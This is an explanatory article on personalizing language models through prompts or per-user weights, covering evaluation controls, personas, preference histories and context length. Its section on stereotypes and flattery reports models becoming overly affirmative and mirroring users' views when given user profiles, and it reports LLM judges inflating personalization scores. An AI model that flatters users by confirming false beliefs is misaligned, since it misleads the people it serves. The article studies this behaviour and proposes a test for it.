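# Personalizing a language model through its prompt or through per-user training

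## The two approaches and how to tell whether they work

A large language model writes text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of the text so far. Before release, developers usually train it further on human judgments, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the training shifts the model toward the answers they preferred. The usual procedure pools everyone's judgments into one signal, so where people disagree, the model ends up nearer the majority. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that the resulting "average user" may resemble nobody.

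Personalization means fitting a model to one person. Developers can leave the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged and supply information about the person each time the model answers, or they can train some weights on that person's data and load them when that person writes. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM-X* that commercial assistants typically put user information in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. In a position paper, Gârbacea expects the two approaches to be combined, with the prompt carrying the immediate context and trained weights carrying stable, long-term preferences. Developers would still need to measure whether either approach works for a given person.

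### One user, two formulas

Ines has used an assistant for some months. On 200 occasions, it gave her two answers to a prompt and she picked the one she liked better. She likes short answers with sources but has never told the assistant so. Each pick is recorded as a *comparison*, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the one the user preferred. These 200 comparisons make up her *preference history*, the record of past choices, ratings or writings that a system may use to personalize.

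With *in-context personalization*, one shared model reads that history whenever it answers her:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, H_u)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a possible response and $H_u$ is the history of user $u$. The *policy* $\pi$ is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and $\theta$ is its weights. Ines shares these weights with every other user; only the input differs. The input might include only five of her 200 comparisons, or instead a *persona*, a short text such as "prefers brief answers and wants to see sources", which Ines could write herself or a model could infer from her picks.

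With *per-user weights*, the history leaves the input and goes into the model:

$$\pi_{\theta_u}(y \mid x)$$

A developer trains on Ines's 200 comparisons, stores the result as $\theta_u$ and loads it when she writes. The prompt then contains only what she typed. If she makes a 201st comparison tomorrow, the developer can add it to the shared model's prompt immediately, but $\theta_u$ won't reflect it until someone updates it.

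Some methods fall between the two approaches. The personalized model in *PRISM-X* uses the same language-model weights for everyone but adds ten vectors per user in front of the prompt. These vectors are part of the input, like a prompt, but they are learned through training, so they are also a very small set of per-user weights.

### What the training works with

Comparisons come without scores, and training needs a quantity to push up or down. A *reward model* supplies one: it takes a prompt and a response and returns a number $r(x,y)$, higher for responses that people, or one person, would like more. The *Bradley-Terry* formula connects those numbers to choices. In the notation of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, the probability that someone prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ is

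$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Training on pooled data produces one scale for all users. A personalized reward model, $r(x, y \mid H_u)$, also takes user information, so the same long answer without a source can score low for Ines and high for her neighbour.

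*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, by minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ controls how far the new policy may drift from it.

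Retraining every weight for every user would mean storing a full copy of the model per person. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the model and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices, so that $W$ becomes $W + BA$, with $B$ and $A$ both thin. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries; a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% as many. A file of such numbers is a *LoRA adapter*, and Ines can have her own. (Nothing ties LoRA to individuals, though. Developers often train one adapter for everybody.)

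The shared model relies on *in-context learning*, which means that it picks up a pattern from examples in its input and applies it to the next case while its weights stay fixed. If the input contains a dozen of Ines's comparisons followed by a new pair, the model may infer that Ines will prefer the shorter answer with links. Ordinary language models can do this to a degree without special preparation. *Meta-learning* prepares a model for it by training on many small tasks (here, users), so that the model needs only a few examples to learn a new one. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023), for instance, randomly splits each training group's preferences into a part that the model sees and a part that it must predict. An *in-context preference predictor* is a model trained across many users to predict a new user's preferences from a few examples in its input.

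### Measuring whether a system tracks a person

The easiest measure to run is accuracy on held-out comparisons. An evaluator gives the system 170 of Ines's 200 comparisons, then counts how often it picks the same response she did in the other 30. Random guessing scores about 50%. For reward models that output a number, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) counts a comparison as correct only if the chosen response gets a strictly higher score, so a tie is an error.

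Accuracy measures how often a reward model scores the preferred response higher, but not by how much, so it can hide damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models after randomly swapping a set share of the labels. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by 0.9 points, which few quality checks would catch. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving once 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller of two models and 33% for the larger. Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how useful they are for steering a policy.

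Held-out comparisons also cover only existing answers, but a personalized policy writes new ones, which the user has to be asked to judge. A *win rate* is the share of cases in which the user prefers the personalized answer to an alternative. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 people who had rated model answers two years earlier for PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: an off-the-shelf model, a model with a description of that person in its prompt, a model tuned on everybody's pooled preferences, and a model tuned with that person's own preferences.

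Evaluations should also report ties. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with their stored memories and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and rated the rest about equal. The researchers chose pairs in which memory substantially changed the answer, so the figures describe those cases rather than everyday use. They still count against the assumption that knowing more about the user makes an answer better.

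Asking users costs money, so many researchers have a second language model judge in their place, but these judges are poor at predicting what individual users prefer. In the same study, an LLM judge with access to the user's memories predicted clear preferences with 59.6% accuracy, and it favoured the memory-based answers much more often than the users did. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, report that human raters found personalized answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges gave inflated scores. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), which tested personalized research reports with real users, also tried four LLM judges, and none beat always predicting the more common verdict. One reason may be that judges reward the look of personalization. In *APM* (2026), the judge's personalization score rose by 369%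 when researchers told a model to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user.

Simulated users have the same weakness. In *PRISM-X*, simulators recovered the overall ranking of the four models, but on individual judgments they agreed with people far less than people agreed with themselves. A simulation may therefore be good enough for choosing between systems, but it is poor evidence that a system has understood Ines.

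Surveys have fixed answer options, so no one has to judge free text. For each question, Zhao and colleagues compare the distribution of answers that a model predicts for a group with the group's actual distribution, then average the similarity across questions. This score suits groups but is limited for individuals. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out that the totals would still match if the predicted answers were randomly reassigned among the respondents. For an individual, the score should be how often the prediction matches that person's own answer.

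### Controls

Suppose a system scores 70% on Ines's held-out comparisons. It may have learned her taste, but it may also have learned that most people dislike rambling, or that Ines mostly asks about tax law, where answers with sources tend to be preferred. Several controls help separate these explanations.

The obvious comparison is with a baseline without personalization, but the result depends on how that baseline is built. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied a system that reads a compressed user history while sorting news articles into 15 categories. Blanking out the history at test time lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, but a model trained without any history came within 2.3 points of the personalized one. The larger figure includes the harm from removing an input the model had learned to depend on. Because the task is classification, the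 effect sizes may not carry over to comparisons between answers.

The baseline should also be trained on the same pooled data. Users in *PRISM-X* preferred the individually tuned model to the off-the-shelf one, but its advantage over the model tuned on pooled preferences was marginal. If the researchers had tested it only against the off-the-shelf model, the benefit of extra training would have looked like a benefit of personalization.

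Another check is to give the system someone else's history. *APeB* (2026) tested whether three models could tell which of two products a shopper had bought. With a different shopper's history of equal length, the models did about as well as with no history, so extra text alone didn't help. With the real history, they did substantially better. But a stranger's history differs in subject as well as taste, and Romanova and colleagues show how much the subject can matter. Swapping in a random user's history lowered their system's score by 10.1 points, and a similar user's history lowered it by 3.6. With an artificial history assembled from other people's articles, matched on category and text similarity, the drop was only 0.9 points, too small to distinguish firmly from zero with three training runs. Category labels alone, without any article text, reproduced 86% of the gap between a user's own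 history and a random one. For Ines, a fair swap would use the history of someone who asks about the same things but likes long answers.

Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, shuffles each user's ratings among the items that user rated. This preserves how generously the person grades but breaks the link between ratings and particular items. The control matters because a system can beat a no-history baseline by a wide margin just by learning that someone grades harshly. On ratings of coats, the shuffle raised the average error of two language models by 0.144 and 0.205 points on a five-point scale, so the models had used the links. On films, where the models saw only genres, the increases were 0.020 and 0.029, which Gupta could not distinguish from zero.

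For comparisons, the closest equivalent is to reverse the labels. Swapping "preferred" and "rejected" throughout Ines's history makes it describe somebody who likes long answers without sources. A system that uses the labels should then change many of its predictions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tried this on reward models that take past comparisons as input, and only 14.05% of the initially correct predictions changed. On one of their three datasets, the models got about half of the training comparisons right without the history, which is chance, and 97% or more with it. It therefore seems unlikely that predictions on that dataset stayed the same because some answers are simply better for everyone. The models clearly used the history there, but the average result suggests that models like these rely more on its content than on which answers the user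 preferred.

Results for *seen users*, whose data was in the shared training set, should be reported separately from results for *new users*, who arrive afterwards. The model can use a seen user's history to identify that person and recall habits it learned in training. Romanova and colleagues found that a user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for seen users and by 0.65 points for new ones, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2. They also trained a model with each user's history consistently replaced by that of one particular other user. It reached 78.9% accuracy, against 79.4% with the right histories. This is consistent with the model using histories to identify users, although it may also have learned from their content. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) shows a workable design on Reddit summaries, with 100 or 150 training comparisons for each seen user, 50 for each new user, and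 separate test sets for the two groups.

### The ceiling and the floor

People's preferences are inconsistent, which limits how accurately any system can predict them. Ten participants in the study of stored memories came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called it much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a small sample, but other evidence points the same way. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the ratings differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In an experiment by Wu, 50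 people chose between answers and then had to justify their choice on a page that sometimes presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

A predictor can be right about a person's choices more often than she agrees with herself. Suppose Ines chooses her favoured side of a comparison with probability $q$ each time, independently. Her two choices agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, while a perfect predictor, which always names the favoured side, is right with probability $q$. If $q$ is 0.8 for every comparison, she agrees with herself 68% of the time and the predictor is right 80% of the time. If she instead chooses firmly on some comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest, 68% agreement limits the predictor to 68% accuracy. The true ceiling on accuracy lies between those values, and it moves if her taste changes. Some instability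 does look like change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) fitted models to people's repeated moral choices and found that the models from two sessions agreed less the more time had passed between them.

The floor is what a shared model achieves without knowing the user. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, measured both the floor and the ceiling for 1,052 US adults on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The figures come from the 2026 revision.

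| Prediction of a person's survey answers | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with the person's demographics in its prompt | 60.4% |
| Model with the person's interview and other survey answers in its prompt | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with the same information, also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

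The trained model in the fifth row does not have per-user weights. It was trained on data from other participants, and the person's own information still came through the prompt. The most common answer scores 20.2 points below the two-week retest, and the model with interview and survey in its prompt closes 13.5 of those points, or two thirds. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 makes the model look better, at 92%, but the most common answer already gets 75% on that scale. In their work on digital twins, Wang and colleagues cite a system that reaches 87.7% of the retest benchmark, and the same caution applies to that figure.

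Dong and colleagues call the distance between floor and ceiling the "room for personalization", and it varies widely between datasets. In the Reddit summaries they use, a majority vote over five annotators already agrees with each annotator 81% to 87% of the time. They estimate, without measuring it, that human consistency probably stays below 0.9. If that is the limit on accuracy, any method can gain only about 3 to 9 points. P-SOUPS is a synthetic dataset of simulated users who have deliberately opposed tastes and never contradict themselves. There the majority vote agrees with each user only 51% to 59% of the time, so the room exceeds 40 points. A method can therefore do very well on P-SOUPS and add almost nothing on the summaries, and the gains that Dong and colleagues measured followed this pattern.

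If nearly everyone likes short answers with sources, as Ines does, a shared model will serve her well and her 200 comparisons will add little. Averages can also hide the person who would gain most from personalization. In a third dataset, Personal-LLM, which also uses simulated users, the majority vote agrees with one user 93% of the time and with another only 33%, so accuracy should be reported for each user alongside the mean.

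### How many comparisons, and how many users

Say the system gets 65% of Ines's 30 held-out comparisons right. The standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{30}} \approx 0.087$$

or about 8.7 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 82%, which includes pure guessing. Testing on all 200 comparisons would bring the error down to 3.4 points, but then nothing would remain for the system to learn from.

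Testing both methods on the same 30 comparisons helps only a little. If the methods give different verdicts on a fifth of them, the difference in accuracy still has a standard error of about 8 points, too large to detect a real advantage of 3 points. With 100 users and 30 comparisons each, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points, which is small enough to detect it. That figure assumes that the advantage is the same for every user. It will vary, so the uncertainty has to include that variation. Romanova and colleagues account for this by resampling whole users when they compute their confidence intervals.

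Real datasets have less data per user than Ines's history. In the filtered data used for *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), the median user had 22 comparisons in PRISM and 7 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models. Even if all 7 were used for testing, the standard error for one such user would be 18 points. Researchers therefore need much less data from each person to tell which method does better across a few hundred people than to tell which does better for any one of them.

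## What to put in the prompt: personas, past choices and comparisons

Ines and her neighbour are both 58-year-old bookkeepers in Porto, but only her neighbour likes long answers. A developer using in-context personalization has to decide what to put in the prompt so that a shared model, with no special training, treats them differently.

### Demographic facts

The cheapest information is the kind found on a registration form:

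> The user is a 58-year-old woman who lives in Porto and works as a bookkeeper. Answer her question: can I deduct the cost of a home office?

The model has to infer what people like Ines tend to want. It can reasonably assume that Portuguese tax law applies, but nothing in the prompt distinguishes her from her neighbour.

Early tests tried to steer models toward the views of groups. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested 22 US demographic groups on 500 contentious survey questions. They put the group in the prompt as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they counted only the format that worked best, which makes the models look easier to steer. Most models moved modestly closer to the group's real distribution of answers but still represented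 some groups better than others. Even with no group in the prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. It matched the most common view among liberals and moderates but missed the disagreement within those groups.

The gains are small partly because demographics explain little of what people think about most texts. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, took ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity or politeness. A regression on everything the datasets recorded about the raters, which sometimes included attitudes and habits, explained at most 10.6% of the variance in ratings, compared with 72% of the variance in votes at the 2012 US presidential election. The regression was linear, so it could have missed some combinations of traits. Ines's choice between two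 tax answers is probably more like a toxicity rating than a vote. When Hu and Collier put the same facts into prompts, the gains were small and uneven, and GPT-4 predicted toxicity ratings slightly worse with them.

This is still mostly true of newer models. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 people's demographics, its survey predictions were only about one point better than always guessing the most common answer.

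### A persona the user writes

Ines could describe herself instead:

> The user writes: "I've kept books for small firms for thirty years. I'm practical and a bit impatient." Answer her question: "Can I deduct the cost of a home office?"

The model now has to infer from a character sketch what the answer should be like. "Impatient" suggests that it should be short, but nothing in the sketch suggests that it should cite sources. Park and colleagues tested similar personas, using a brief paragraph each participant wrote about their background and personality. The model predicted 59.7% of survey answers correctly, no better than with demographics alone.

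A self-description is more useful if it states the preference itself, as in "keep it short and link to the official guidance". The model then has little to infer except when the instruction applies. Getting Ines to write such a description is difficult. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* points out that users often struggle to write good prompts and may not know their own preferences well enough to state them.

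### Past answers and writings

The third option is to show the model things Ines has said or done before:

> The user has said that she checks every figure against the official rules and stops reading a newsletter after the first page. Answer her question: can I deduct the cost of a home office?

The model has to work out which of these facts bears on the request and carry it over. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) showed why this can beat demographics. Survey respondents who shared all their recorded demographics still agreed only moderately, with a score of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The researchers then asked text-davinci-003 to predict individual answers, using 100 people for each of 15 topics. It got 43% right with no user information and 47% with demographics and ideology. Adding the eight past opinions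 most similar to the question raised this to 54%. The eight opinions alone reached 52%, so demographics added little once the model had them. (Zhao and colleagues later used a prompt with a few past answers as a baseline for Group Preference Optimization.)

Much longer records can help more. Park and colleagues interviewed each participant for about two hours, and the transcript alone raised accuracy to 69.4%. Using participants' answers to other survey questions instead gave 69.3%. The researchers had removed test questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but they estimated that a transcript still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student is unlikely to report having a supervisor at work. The participants' phrasing mattered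 little, since replacing each transcript with a bulleted summary of its facts lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

The same records didn't help with choices in economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with both the interview and the survey in the prompt, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 when predicting the sample's average choice for everyone.

A larger test was more discouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters covering personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and more. The model then predicted the same people's answers in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed these predictions by subtracting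 the average human answer to each question and measuring how much of the remaining variation between people the model explained.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people | Variation between people explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 | 0.10% |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 | 2.19% |
| Full record of 500+ answers | 0.748 | 0.197 | 4.44% |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the answer scale, and random answers already score 0.629. On that measure, the model did not predict significantly better with the full record than with 14 demographic facts. The other two columns show that it did use the full record, though weakly. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to other participants, the 4.44% fell to almost nothing. More recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better, scoring 2.19% to 3.44%.

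People are inconsistent, so some of the missing variation is unpredictable. To find out how much, Ahn and colleagues used a related survey that had asked the same people the same questions twice. They split the answer of person $u$ to question $i$ into four parts:

$$a_{ui} = m_i + p_u + s_{ui} + \varepsilon_{ui}$$

Here $m_i$ is the average answer to the question across everybody, $p_u$ is the person's general tendency to answer high or low, $s_{ui}$ is their stable reaction to this particular question, and $\varepsilon_{ui}$ is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. A tendency by Ines to rate all answers generously would be part of $p_u$, while a tendency to mark down long answers without sources would be part of $s_{ui}$. Once the average is removed, $p_u$ accounts for 6.4% of the variance, $s_{ui}$ for 54.8% and noise for 38.8%. The model recovered about a third of the general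 tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part, which accounts for most of the stable differences between people.

These results seem to conflict with the nine-point gain from interviews. The difference probably depends on how closely the information in the prompt resembles the question. The survey prompts in Park and colleagues' study contained other answers from the same kind of attitude survey, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. The reanalysis supports this explanation. The question-specific part that the model recovered was 13.4% of the variance between people on ten questions about support for policies, but 0.4% on 29 other questions, although people's stable differences were nearly as large there. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) similarly found that a model playing a particular company's finance chief predicted that person's optimism best when the prompt contained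 the person's answers to earlier surveys. For Ines, a few past choices between tax answers are therefore likely to be more useful than a long personality test.

Even relevant records may hold more than an untrained model can extract. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple regression to predict answers from the same records, using other participants' answers to each question. It explained 9.0% of the variation between people in the new studies, twice the language model's share, and 15.4% in the repeated survey, where the language model explained 5.3%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the language model saw nobody's answers to the questions it had to predict, but it shows what training across users could add.

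Free writing and shopping histories give similar results. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality questionnaires from their own writing. Many predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's default guess, which keeps the average error low but doesn't capture how individuals differ. GPT-4 did best, but only on some traits. In *APeB*, models had to pick the product a shopper wanted from a list of candidates. Adding six of the shopper's past records from the same category raised GPT-5.2's share of correct first choices only from 23.8% to 24.7%. A recommender trained on such histories gained substantially, so the records did contain usable information.

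### Labelled comparisons

Ines's 200 comparisons are the most direct evidence of what she likes in an answer. A short prompt might describe two of them, though a real one would normally include the full text of the responses:

> The user asked when a VAT return was due and preferred a two-line answer with a link to the tax office over six paragraphs without a link. She then asked about mileage claims and preferred one paragraph with a link over a full page without one. Answer her new question: can I deduct the cost of a home office?

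The same material can also be given to a model acting as a judge. The prompt template in *EpiPersona* (2026) lists past conversations, each with two responses and the word "First" or "Second" to show which one the user chose. The model then predicts which response the user would choose from a new pair.

In either case, the model has to infer why she chose as she did, a problem the SynthesizeMe paper calls *preference attribution*. The paper distinguishes content (what the response tells the user) from presentation (how it does so). Both choices above fit a taste for short answers and a taste for links equally well, and ten more of the same kind wouldn't settle which she has. A comparison between a short answer without a link and a long answer with one would. A developer with room for only a few examples should therefore include some in which the likely reasons favor different responses.

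A choice may also reflect the situation. Ines may want two lines about a deadline but two pages about appealing a penalty. *EpiPersona* extracts preferences from a history and separates stable ones, such as values and social role, from those that depend on the situation, such as tone, format and the user's immediate goal.

### Inferring a persona from comparisons

A developer can have the model write down its conclusions about a user's history once, instead of interpreting the raw history at every request. *Personalized RewardBench* provides some evidence that this helps. Adding up to ten of a user's past posts to the input of ordinary reward models made them less accurate than they were with no history. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the no-history level, when a separately trained model first turned the posts into a list of criteria for the answer. Those reward models had been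 trained on prompts and responses alone, so a general chat model may handle raw history better.

SynthesizeMe infers a persona from comparisons without changing the model's weights. For Ines it would work like this:

1. **Propose reasons.** The model reads a past prompt and its two responses without seeing her choice. It explains which response she might prefer and why, then makes a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the procedure discards the explanation.
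2. **Check them.** The surviving explanations go into a prompt, and the model uses them to predict comparisons that played no part in the first step. The procedure does this for ten random subsets of her history and keeps the set of explanations that predicts best.
3. **Write the persona.** One further call turns those explanations into a short description, such as "wants the answer first, in a few lines, with a link to official guidance".
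4. **Select examples.** With the persona now in the prompt, the model goes through her history again, also in ten trials. The procedure keeps the worked examples that best predict the held-out comparisons, and the final prompt contains both persona and examples.

The researchers also used an automatic optimizer to improve the instructions for writing personas. They ran it once, on users from PRISM, and the improved instructions worked on Chatbot Arena too.

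The second step matters because a wrong reason, such as that Ines likes a friendly tone, will still give the right prediction about half the time by luck. How well the check catches wrong reasons depends on how much data there is. SynthesizeMe used the first half of each user's conversations to propose reasons, the next fifth to check them and the rest for the final test. Ines's 200 comparisons would leave about 40 for the check, but the median user in the paper's Chatbot Arena data had only 7, which leaves one or two. Even with four, if ten sets of worthless explanations each amounted to independent coin tosses, there is a 48% chance that at least one set would predict all four correctly. The procedure therefore chooses largely at random for users with short histories.

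The resulting personas were also rather generic. PRISM users had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each inferred persona strongly matched its user's statement. With the largest model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, 56.1% did. But personas also matched the statements of randomly chosen users 46% to 47% of the time. A description such as "values clear, well-structured information" suits almost anyone. With the same Llama model, personas alone did not improve predictions of users' choices, but the selected examples did.

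Zhang and colleagues collected 550 real conversations and had people judge the user attributes that models extracted from them. The models struggled to extract attributes correctly, and they disagreed with people about which ones were relevant to a new prompt. A written persona can also leave out useful information. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) cites an earlier result in which a summary persona predicted people's answers less well than their full survey record. But Ines can read and correct a persona, which would be tedious with 200 comparisons.

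### Stereotypes, copied examples and flattery

A model that stereotypes gives similar people the same answer. Ines and her neighbour might both get a patient explanation of what a spreadsheet is, because the model associates their age with little technical experience. Park and colleagues measured this by comparing predictions made from demographics with generic predictions, which used no personal information. The two agreed 75% of the time, while the demographic predictions agreed with the person only 61% of the time. When the prompt included the interview and survey, the predictions agreed with the generic ones 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

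Self-written personas did not prevent stereotyping. In a separate test, predictions based on them agreed with the demographic prediction more often than with the person, by 15.6 points. Stereotyped predictions also link people's attitudes too closely to their political ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among the people themselves, 0.57 in predictions from demographics, and still 0.38 in predictions from the full records.

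*APM* offers a way to test whether a system relies on stereotypes. It links simulated users' attributes to style preferences at random, so older users might prefer slang in one run and formal prose in the next. Because stereotypes don't help, a model has to infer each user's preferences from the conversations.

Examples carry a different risk, which is that the model may copy their form even when Ines wouldn't want it. If every preferred answer in the prompt is two lines long and links to the tax office, the model may write two lines with that link when she asks for help with a letter of condolence. In the label-reversal experiment described earlier, reward models given past comparisons changed few of their correct predictions when the labels were swapped, which suggests that the danger is real. That experiment measured predictions, though, and the result may not hold for written answers.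 A developer can run the same check on text by reversing the labels in Ines's prompt. If the answers are still short and still include the link, the model isn't following her choices.

Flattery is harder to notice because the user may like it. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without that context. They looked at how often models were overly affirmative and how often they mirrored the user's viewpoint. Profiles stored in memory were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative responses, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added context was synthetic and unrelated to the user, so part of the effect may come from just having a longer conversation in the prompt.

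Mirroring increased only when a model could accurately infer what the user thought. Better inference about Ines could therefore increase mirroring, and comparisons may add to it if she tends to choose answers that agree with her. Suppose she believes that her home office is fully deductible, but the rules allow her to deduct only part of it. A well-personalized answer would correct her in two lines with a link, while a flattering one would be just as short but confirm her belief. A developer can test for this by asking the same factual questions with and without her profile and checking that the length and format change but the conclusion doesn't.

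## How much history fits, and what to do when it does not

Ines's 200 comparisons take up a lot of room in a prompt. Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a typical prompt of hers has 50 tokens, the short answer she preferred has 150 and the long one she rejected has 500. One comparison then takes 700 tokens, and the whole history takes

$$200 \times 700 = 140{,}000$$

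tokens, about as much text as a novel. With in-context personalization, the model would have to read all of it before every answer, including the two-line ones.

At the same length per comparison, the median PRISM user's history takes only 15,400 tokens and the median Chatbot Arena user's only 4,900. Length becomes a problem for people who use an assistant for months, and sooner if the developer keeps whole conversations as well as comparisons.

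### Window size, accuracy and cost

A model's *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. When the Group Preference Optimization paper appeared in 2023, language models could hold only about 15 to 20 survey examples. Llama 2, a widely used open model of that year, had a window of 4,096 tokens, enough for five of Ines's comparisons. A window of 128,000 tokens holds 182 of them, slightly less than her whole history. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) tested four models on histories of a million tokens, enough for more than 1,400 comparisons. Some newer models still have smaller windows. *PRAGMA* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested histories of 127,000 to 194,000 tokens and had to leave the open model gpt-oss-120b out of the full-history test because some histories didn't fit.

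A history that fits in the context window can still be too long for the model to use well. Models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long input, and they may fail to connect a preference with a request that comes much later.

A longer prompt also takes more computation to read. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each token attends to every earlier one. For 140,000 tokens that makes about 9.8 billion pairs in each attention head, compared with about 6 million for the 3,500 tokens of five comparisons. The number of pairs is therefore about 1,600 times larger, while the rest of the computation grows in proportion to length and is 40 times larger. The user waits longer for the answer to start. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes this delay as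 a main drawback of keeping examples in the prompt, especially on phones.

*Prefix caching* removes much of the repeated work. The server stores its intermediate results from reading the start of a prompt and reuses them when the next prompt starts with exactly the same tokens. If Ines's history comes first and her question last, the server can read the 140,000 tokens once and then read only each new question. Any change invalidates the cache from that point on, so new comparisons should go at the end of the history. Caches also expire, so someone who writes once a day may gain little. Caching doesn't enlarge the context window or help the model find anything in the history.

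### Whether models follow a preference many turns later

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, introduced PrefEval, a benchmark of 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later request. In one example, a user mentions disliking jazz and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans, where a generic answer would probably recommend jazz. The researchers put unrelated conversation between the two and had another model judge whether the answer respected the preference. (They checked 200 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found 5% wrong.) They also tried adding one sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's stated preferences. These are the results for restaurant requests while travelling:

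| Model | 3,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens, with reminder | 103,000 tokens | 103,000 tokens, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Length can't explain the failures at 3,000 tokens, because a one-sentence reminder to follow the user's preference raised Gemini's accuracy from 7% to 91%. Gemini could find the preference but usually didn't apply it unless reminded. At 103,000 tokens the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, but o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, still got 98%. PrefEval's best-known finding, that accuracy falls below 10% within ten turns, therefore describes older models answering without a reminder. Fine-tuning also helped Mistral 7B, a small model. After training on 80% of the topics, it did better on the remaining topics than it had with retrieval.

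Newer models have improved on this, but they still do worse with longer histories. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on histories of 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini followed users' preferences far better than the other models did, but their scores also fell more clearly as the history grew. At a fixed length of 142,000 tokens, scores were lower when most of the unrelated conversation came after the last clue to a preference instead of between clues. Models also did worse when users only hinted at a preference than when they stated it.

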